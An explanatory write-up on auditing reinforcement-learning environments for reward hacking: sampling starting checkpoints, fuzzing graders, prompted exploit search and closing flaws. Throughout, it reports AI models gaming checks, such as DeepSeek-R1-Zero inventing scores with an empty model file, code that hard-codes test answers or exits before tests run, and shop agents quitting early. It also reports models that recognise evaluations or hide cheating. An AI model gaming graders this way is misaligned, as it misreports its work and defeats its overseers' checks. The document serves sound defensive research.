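### Rare steps in long tasks

An agent using tools may need to make several unusual choices before an exploit succeeds. In one data-processing task from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the agent had to train a model and report its performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that the script never loaded the trained model. It then made up plausible scores and submitted them with an empty model file.

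Suppose a starting policy takes each step of this exploit at the following invented rates, given that it has taken all the previous steps.

| Step | At the start | After training improves ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the checking script | 20% | 90% |
| Notices that the script never loads the model | 10% | 10% |
| Decides to invent the scores | 5% | 5% |
| Writes them in the required format | 30% | 90% |
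| **Whole exploit** | **0.03%** | **0.4%** |

Before training, 1,000 rollouts would have about a 74% chance of containing no exploit. Reading the checking script and getting the format right also help with honest work, so training can make both more common without ever rewarding the exploit. In this example, these two changes alone make the exploit about 13 times as common, so 1,000 rollouts would then contain about four exploits.

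The developer can measure the steps separately, since each is far more common than the whole exploit. For example, the developer could start 200 rollouts from a point where the agent has already read the script and noticed the gap. If the agent invents scores 5% of the time from there, about ten rollouts would show it. Multiplying the rates of the steps gives an estimate of how often the whole exploit occurs. This method works only for routes the developer has thought of, and the agent may behave differently after a prepared history than after one it produced itself.

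Longer tasks also offer more opportunities to cheat. In Thaman's benchmark, which links tasks into chains of up to seven steps, exploit rates are low for chains of one or two steps, rise moderately up to four, and jump sharply at five. He thinks the jump occurs because the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is right. The average exploit rate for five-step chains is 8.1%, but each of the 13 models ran only five chains of each length, so that average represents about five chains out of 65.

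The exploit rate rose for all 13 models when the tasks were made harder but the opportunities to cheat stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2%. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own, but a rise in every model is unlikely to be due to chance. An audit that uses short or easy tasks to save money will therefore tend to underestimate the exploit rate on the tasks that matter most.

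Long tasks make large audits expensive. Thaman puts the cost at $5 to $50 per episode for frontier models. Showing that the exploit rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes with no exploit, which would cost $15,000 to $150,000 at those prices.

The benchmark also compares models with different training. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training used mainly worked examples, had an exploit rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. Among OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, those that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also had higher rates. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds smaller increases, of 32% to 170%, in four pairs of open models with and without such training.

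R1-Zero was trained from the base model rather than from V3, so V3's 0.6% isn't R1-Zero's initial exploit rate, and the DeepSeek figures shouldn't be read as the start and end of one run. The two models also differ in the rest of their training after the base model. The benchmark's small rates are uncertain too. It reports a rate of 0.4% for V3 on data-processing tasks, which is hard to reconcile with ten instances of six steps each, where a single exploit would be 1.7%. The benchmark also counts exploitative actions even when the final answer is correct, so its rates aren't quite the share of outputs that earn an undeserved reward.

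All of these errors can occur even if the policy behaves the same way in the audit as in training. It may behave differently if it can recognise an evaluation, an ability that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* lists under situational awareness. The audit should therefore resemble training as closely as possible.

### False alarms

Some false alarms come from mistakes in the true-reward check. When Lyu and colleagues compared their answer checker's results with hand labels on 200 outputs, the two differed on five, all correct answers in the wrong format. Such mistakes matter more when exploits are rare. Suppose the policy solves 20% of problems honestly and exploits the grader 0.1% of the time, and the check wrongly rejects 1% of honest solutions. The check would flag 0.2% of outputs by mistake, twice as many as the real exploits. Reading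 the flagged outputs catches most of these mistakes, and there are usually few enough to read.

Other alarms are about real exploits that training doesn't amplify. In the judge experiments, several patterns earned more than nine rewards per step on easy problems but never became more common. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, which one researcher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, gives a more detailed example. The researcher tried to produce reward hacking with GRPO and failed seven times.

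In Wordle, the player has six guesses to find a five-letter word. After each guess, green tiles mark correct letters in the right place, and yellow tiles mark correct letters in the wrong place. The researcher took a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned it to play reasonably well, and then trained it on proxy rewards that gave points for coloured tiles. The true reward was higher the sooner the model found the word. A policy could exploit some of the proxies by collecting yellow tiles instead of trying to win.

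The researcher calculated that the exploit, collecting tiles, would at first earn only about 0.03 to 0.04 more than playing normally, even under a proxy that rewarded yellow tiles more than green ones. If rewards within a group typically differed by 0.1, an extra 0.035 would give an advantage of only 0.35, and a few lucky guesses could easily add more. Training on that proxy raised the model's Wordle win rate from 57.5% to 68%.

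For the sixth run, the researcher greatly increased the reward for the exploit by summing the reward over all guesses instead of averaging it. Longer games now earned more, and a policy that collected yellow tiles could earn about 1.2 more than one that won quickly. The starting model already produced games that earned this extra reward. In a sample of 200, two-guess games earned about 1.06 and six-guess games about 2.00, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.47, so an auditor would have had good reason to expect hacking.

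The exploit appeared but didn't last. Between groups 60 and 80, average game length rose to 5.4 guesses and then to 6, the maximum. It had fallen back to 3.75 by group 100, when the run ended. The final model's proxy score was 0.405, almost the same as the starting model's 0.407, and it won slightly fewer games. A seventh run without a KL penalty didn't produce hacking either, so the penalty wasn't the only thing preventing the exploit.

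The runs were very short, at 800 games each (a hundred groups of eight), compared with 76,800 rollouts in each of the judge study's runs, and each setting had only one run. The rise in the middle may also be partly noise, because all eight games in a group share the same secret word, so one hard word can lengthen the whole group. The experiment shows that a profitable exploit in the starting sample doesn't always take over quickly, but a longer run might have ended differently.

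The environment did have a highly rewarded exploit. When the researcher fine-tuned the model on moves from a script that collected yellow tiles, the model's average proxy score rose to 0.521, but it won only 12.5% of its games. The researcher also tried best-of-n selection, having the starting model play 12 games for each of 120 words and fine-tuning it on the three games per word with the highest total reward. The resulting model had a lower average proxy score and a lower true score. Neither experiment would have let the researcher predict the outcome of the GRPO runs.

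Weighting an exploit by its advantage, as the expected-advantage score does, would have correctly identified the early Wordle exploits as weak. It wouldn't have predicted the outcome of the sixth run, where the exploit earned a high reward but still became less common.

Some false alarms are due to chance. One of the researcher's fine-tuned models seemed to be hacking, because its proxy score was well above the starting model's and its true score was 0.051 lower. The researcher repeated the recipe twice and compared each new model with the starting model on the same secret words. The true score changed by −0.002 and +0.002. The researcher withdrew the result, explaining that one run had passed a noisy test by chance. An audit that checks dozens of patterns and reports the most alarming one carries the same risk, so the developer should measure that pattern again on fresh samples.

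### Which errors more samples would reduce

A larger sample helps when the starting policy already produces the exploit, but only rarely, and the check can recognise it. Checking 40,000 outputs instead of 4,000 gives rare kinds of exploit ten times as many chances to appear, and makes the results depend less on luck. The Good–Turing estimate gives some idea of whether to continue. Further sampling will probably find new kinds if many have appeared only once, but probably not many if every kind has appeared several times.

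If a check misses some kinds of exploit, taking more samples won't fix it. Sampling the starting policy also can't show how common an exploit's early steps will become during training, or how the policy would behave if it didn't recognise the audit.

False alarms about real exploits are also hard to reduce by drawing more samples. In the sixth Wordle run, 200 games were enough to show that longer games earned more. Another 20,000 games would have given a more accurate estimate of the difference, but they wouldn't have shown that the model would go back to short games by the end of the run.

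## Running the audit and acting on the result

A developer can avoid some of these errors by making the audit resemble the planned run and by deciding beforehand what would count as a problem. The steps are:

1. Freeze the exact checkpoint that the run will start from, after any fine-tuning.
2. Sample it on the training prompts, with the run's system prompt, tools, temperature and feedback.
3. Score every output with the training grader, then score the rewarded ones again with a stricter check.
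4. Read the outputs that pass only the training grader, and group them by how they earned the reward.
5. Compute a rate and an interval for each group, separately for hard and easy prompts.
6. Multiply each rate by the planned number of rollouts, per step and for the whole run.
7. Repair the grader or the environment, then sample again.
8. Write down a prediction before training starts.

Freezing the checkpoint matters because models differ so much in how often they reward-hack. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that tests by the startup Gray Swan found reward-hacking rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those are finished models from different companies, but Khalifa and colleagues found that even a little fine-tuning changed whether their models learned to hack.

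### An invented audit

Suppose a developer plans to train a coding model with GRPO on 1,000 programming problems, 600 labelled easy and 400 labelled hard. Training will run for 200 steps, each with 16 outputs sampled on each of 16 problems, for 256 rollouts per step and 51,200 in all. The prompt shows three tests. The grader runs those tests in the same process as the model's program and gives a reward of 1 if the process ends without reporting a failure. The stricter check runs 50 hidden tests in a separate process.

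The developer draws four outputs per problem, or 4,000 in total, about 8% of the rollouts in the run. The grader accepts 1,512 of the 2,400 outputs on easy problems (63%) and 176 of the 1,600 on hard ones (11%). The stricter check rejects 72 of these accepted outputs, and the developer reads them all. Sixteen turn out to be correct programs that return a list in an unusual but acceptable order. The other 56 are exploits:

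| How the program earned the reward | Easy problems | Hard problems | Expected per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a case that the three tests don't cover | 18 (0.44–1.2%) | 18 (0.67–1.8%) | 2.3 |
| Hard-codes the answers to the three tests | 2 (0.01–0.30%) | 14 (0.48–1.5%) | 1.0 |
| Exits before the tests run | 0 (0–0.12%) | 4 (0.07–0.64%) | 0.26 |

The ranges are 95% intervals for the rate, calculated as if outputs were independent. The 14 hard-coded programs came from only nine problems, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The developer can estimate that uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole problems instead of single outputs.

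The overall exploit rate is 1.4%, but exploits make up 20% of the rewarded outputs on hard problems, compared with 1.3% on easy ones.

Missed cases form the largest group, but they are 36 different mistakes with little in common, so rewarding one probably does little to encourage the others. Hard-coding is more worrying. The developer searches the rejected outputs too and finds six failed attempts at it on hard problems, so the grader accepted 14 of 20 attempts, or 70%. The average advantage of hard-coding on hard problems is then

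(0.70 − 0.11) / √(0.11 × 0.89) ≈ 1.9

On easy problems, with the same 70% acceptance, it would be only about 0.15.

The four early exits may be the most dangerous group. The grader accepted all four, with an average advantage of 2.8, and the same line of code works on every problem. At 0.26 per step, they start out about as common as the overwritten test function, which overtook correct solutions within 100 steps. Even if training never made early exits more common, the run would reward about 51 of them. The developer doesn't try to predict the timing, because the formula from the judge study was badly wrong when applied to a different training recipe.

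Next, the developer draws 64 more outputs on each of the 12 hard problems where hard-coding or an early exit appeared. The developer calculates these problems' rates from the new outputs only, because the problems were picked for having exploits in the first batch. On the worst problem, 12 of the 64 outputs are exploits and none is an honest solution. Its exploit pass@16 is about 98%, so nearly every group on that problem would reinforce cheating.

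The repaired grader runs newly generated tests in a separate process and requires a result from each one. The developer first regrades the 4,000 stored outputs, which takes no new sampling because the model wrote them without feedback from the grader. All the hard-coded programs and early exits now fail, as do 31 of the 36 programs with missed cases. The repaired grader also wrongly rejects 13 of the 1,632 correct programs, an error rate the developer accepts.

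Passing this test isn't enough, because the developer designed the repairs using those outputs. A fresh sample of 4,000 contains six missed cases and one new exploit, a program that reads the expected answers from a temporary file. The repair created this flaw, because the new test generator left the file behind. The developer deletes the file and confirms that the program now fails. The grader now works much like the stricter check, so the two probably miss some of the same exploits. The developer therefore also reads 100 random outputs that passed both.

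The developer predicts in writing that hard-coding and early exits will each stay below 0.5% of rollouts until step 100, and that any new exploit will show up first on hard problems. The developer also commits to pausing the run if any one kind of exploit exceeds 2% of rewarded rollouts over five steps, which would be about 11 out of 540.

### Feeding the grader wrong answers

Sampling finds only the flaws that the starting policy triggers. *Fuzzing* looks for others by submitting constructed wrong answers to the grader and recording which ones it accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested this on three families of toy graders with deliberately inserted bugs, which checked arithmetic answers, JSON tool calls, and short Python functions. A program generated the wrong answers from templates, for example by contradicting a correct result or by printing the expected output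 instead of returning it. Each answer went to both a buggy grader and a stricter one, and any answer that only the buggy grader accepted indicated a flaw to fix.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted before hardening | After hardening | Most effective single fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83% | 0% | Requiring a marked final answer (83% to 23%) |
| Tool calls | 87% | 0% | Checking the values of arguments (75% to 37%) |
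| Code | 56% | 0% | Ignoring printed text (55% to 26%) |

The zeros are less impressive than they look because the stricter graders check for the same kinds of error that the templates produce. Ray notes that the zeros apply only to the generated cases.

Ray also tested some open-source checkers. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number but no properly marked final answer, so whether accepting them is a flaw depends on what the task requires. Another checker, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A developer who fuzzes a grader should therefore record how many answers the grader could parse.

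Fuzzing measures the grader's false-positive rate, but not the model's propensity to exploit it. The 83% describes Ray's mix of wrong answers, most of which a real policy might almost never produce. Ray also ran two simple optimisers against the buggy graders, and one got 97% of the reward on arithmetic with only 17% of its answers correct. But it chose from a fixed pool of templates that already included the exploits, which a language model would have to come up with itself. In the invented audit, fuzzing could easily have revealed the early exit, but it wouldn't have shown that hard-coding was four times as common as the early exit.

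### Asking a model to cheat

A developer can also tell a capable model to look for exploits, as Xiaomi's team did with its hack agent. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* compares models given this instruction with models not given it, using an earlier version of djinn, EleutherAI's library of flawed graders. EleutherAI fine-tuned each model on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and then tested it on 13 other kinds.

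| Model, after fine-tuning | Exploits found when told to look | Exploits found when not told |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | about 35% | below 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | about 35% | about 25% |

GPT-OSS exploited the graders at least five times as often as the other model when the prompt left out the instruction, but the two look equally likely to cheat if prompted search is the only test.

EleutherAI also trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variants of reinforcement learning. Although models could find many of the graders' flaws when asked, these two learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In the one run EleutherAI shows, the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure graders grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and many of the outputs behind that gap were genuine attempts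 at the task with bugs the tests missed. EleutherAI suspects that the slow learning is related to how rarely Qwen hacks unprompted, but it hadn't yet managed a comparable run with GPT-OSS to check.

An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a grader is sound. Llama models were significantly worse at finding exploits on request, and Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B showed some ability to find one kind of exploit, but only after fine-tuning. A flaw found by fuzzing or prompted search is most useful as an addition to the list of patterns to count in unprompted samples.

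### Closing exploits and testing again

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) describes a fuller cycle of auditing and repair. Their company, AfterQuery, built a simulated clothing shop that an AI agent runs for 30 to 365 days. The score combines the shop's profit (70%), its reliability in shipping and refunds (20%), and how consistently the agent attends to it (10%).

The team reviewed 756 trials from before the repairs and searched the code for exploits. An agent could quit after 5 of 60 work periods and still get full marks for attendance, and agents walked away in 16 trials. In 478 trials, agents avoided fines on at least five unfilled orders because the simulation cancelled open orders at the end. The catalogue gives no counts for some other exploits, such as listing a cheap size that was out of stock to make the whole product look cheap to customers, so the developer doesn't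 know how often agents used them.

The audit also found a bug that penalised honest outputs. The system rounded full refunds up by a fraction of a cent and then rejected them as too large, but it accepted lower refunds. A flaw like this makes exploitation more likely because it lowers the reward for honest outputs in the same group.

For each exploit, the team fixed the simulation and added an automatic test that runs whenever the code changes. They also wrote a script that tries every known exploit each time they recalibrate the scoring. After the fixes, this script scored 0.04 on average, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for scripts that ran the shop honestly.

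Raghuvanshi and colleagues distinguish between "no current model exploits this" and "no optimizer can profit from this". Sampling can support only the first claim, and only for the sampled model. A developer wants to establish the second before a long run, but the exploiter doesn't do that, since it tries only exploits the team already knows. The team also ran 300 episodes of random search and 300 of hill climbing on one task. The best scores were 0.21 and 0.40, well below the pass mark of 0.72. But a scripted honest strategy scores 0.77 on that task and the searches missed it, so they could easily have missed a complicated exploit too.

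The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B in the environment for 36 steps. Its average score on other tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.37, mainly because it shipped more orders on time and handled more returns. It had learned nothing during the first four steps because almost every rollout lost money and got the same profit score of zero, so the team changed the training reward to distinguish large losses from small ones. A developer who changes the reward like this should repeat the audit, because an exploit that did not increase the old reward may increase the new one.

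### What laboratories say they do

After the Hugging Face attack, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (August 2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that its largest planned reinforcement learning run would wait while it conducted "smaller-scale training and evaluations" to assess the model's behaviour and test safeguards. A small trial run can show whether an exploit grows during training, which sampling the starting policy can't show.

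In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires for this to be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend cleaning up training datasets with AI agents and manual review, and adjusting graders to penalise models that try to exploit the environment. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that would block a run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi writes that OpenAI is trying to implement the guidelines, but doubts that even full implementation would be enough.

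Penalizing attempts to cheat addresses a weakness in the July evaluation. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors concluded that an agent unable to answer got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so trying to cheat could not lower its mark. With a penalty, getting caught does lower the mark, though models may learn to hide their attempts.

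By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. Its later post *How we measure alignment* says that the company tracks signs of misalignment across training steps and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. OpenAI also gives "auditor" agents a large computing budget to alter tasks until a model misbehaves, which is a form of prompted search. The post adds that the GPT-6.2 system cards cover failures such as bypassing restrictions and misleading users. These measurements concern models during or after training, and none is a count of exploits by the starting checkpoint.

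Scale is one obstacle to such counts. Financiarul, citing *Fortune*, reports that companies run tens of thousands of reinforcement learning exercises at once, so checking them all for exploits is laborious. Sampling outputs is easier than reviewing them. Four outputs on each of 50,000 tasks make 200,000 rollouts, about as many as in eight steps of Xiaomi's run. But if 1.4% were exploits, as in the invented audit, a person or program would have to read and sort 2,800 of them.

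### Acting on the result

If exploits occur around once per step or more, the developer should delay the run and repair the environment without first trying to forecast when exploitation will start. If no repair is possible, the developer can drop the affected prompts. Either way, the developer needs a new sample, because after one exploit is blocked another can replace it, as happened in the judge study.

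If exploits are rare, perhaps one to five in several thousand outputs, the count doesn't show whether the run is safe or when exploits would become common. The developer should fix the exploits found and check whether they occur on hard prompts and whether one technique works everywhere. A trial of 20 steps, which is 10% of the planned run in the invented audit, would then show whether any exploit is becoming more frequent.

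If the sample contains no exploits, the developer can claim only that exploits the check would recognise are probably rarer than 3/n for this policy on these prompts. With n = 4,000 outputs, that still allows up to about 38 exploits in 51,200 rollouts, even before any amplification by training. The developer can reasonably start the run if the stricter check monitors rewarded rollouts from the first step. Even if a flaw found by fuzzing or prompted search never appeared in the sample, the developer should fix it when that takes little work, because training may still lead the policy to it.
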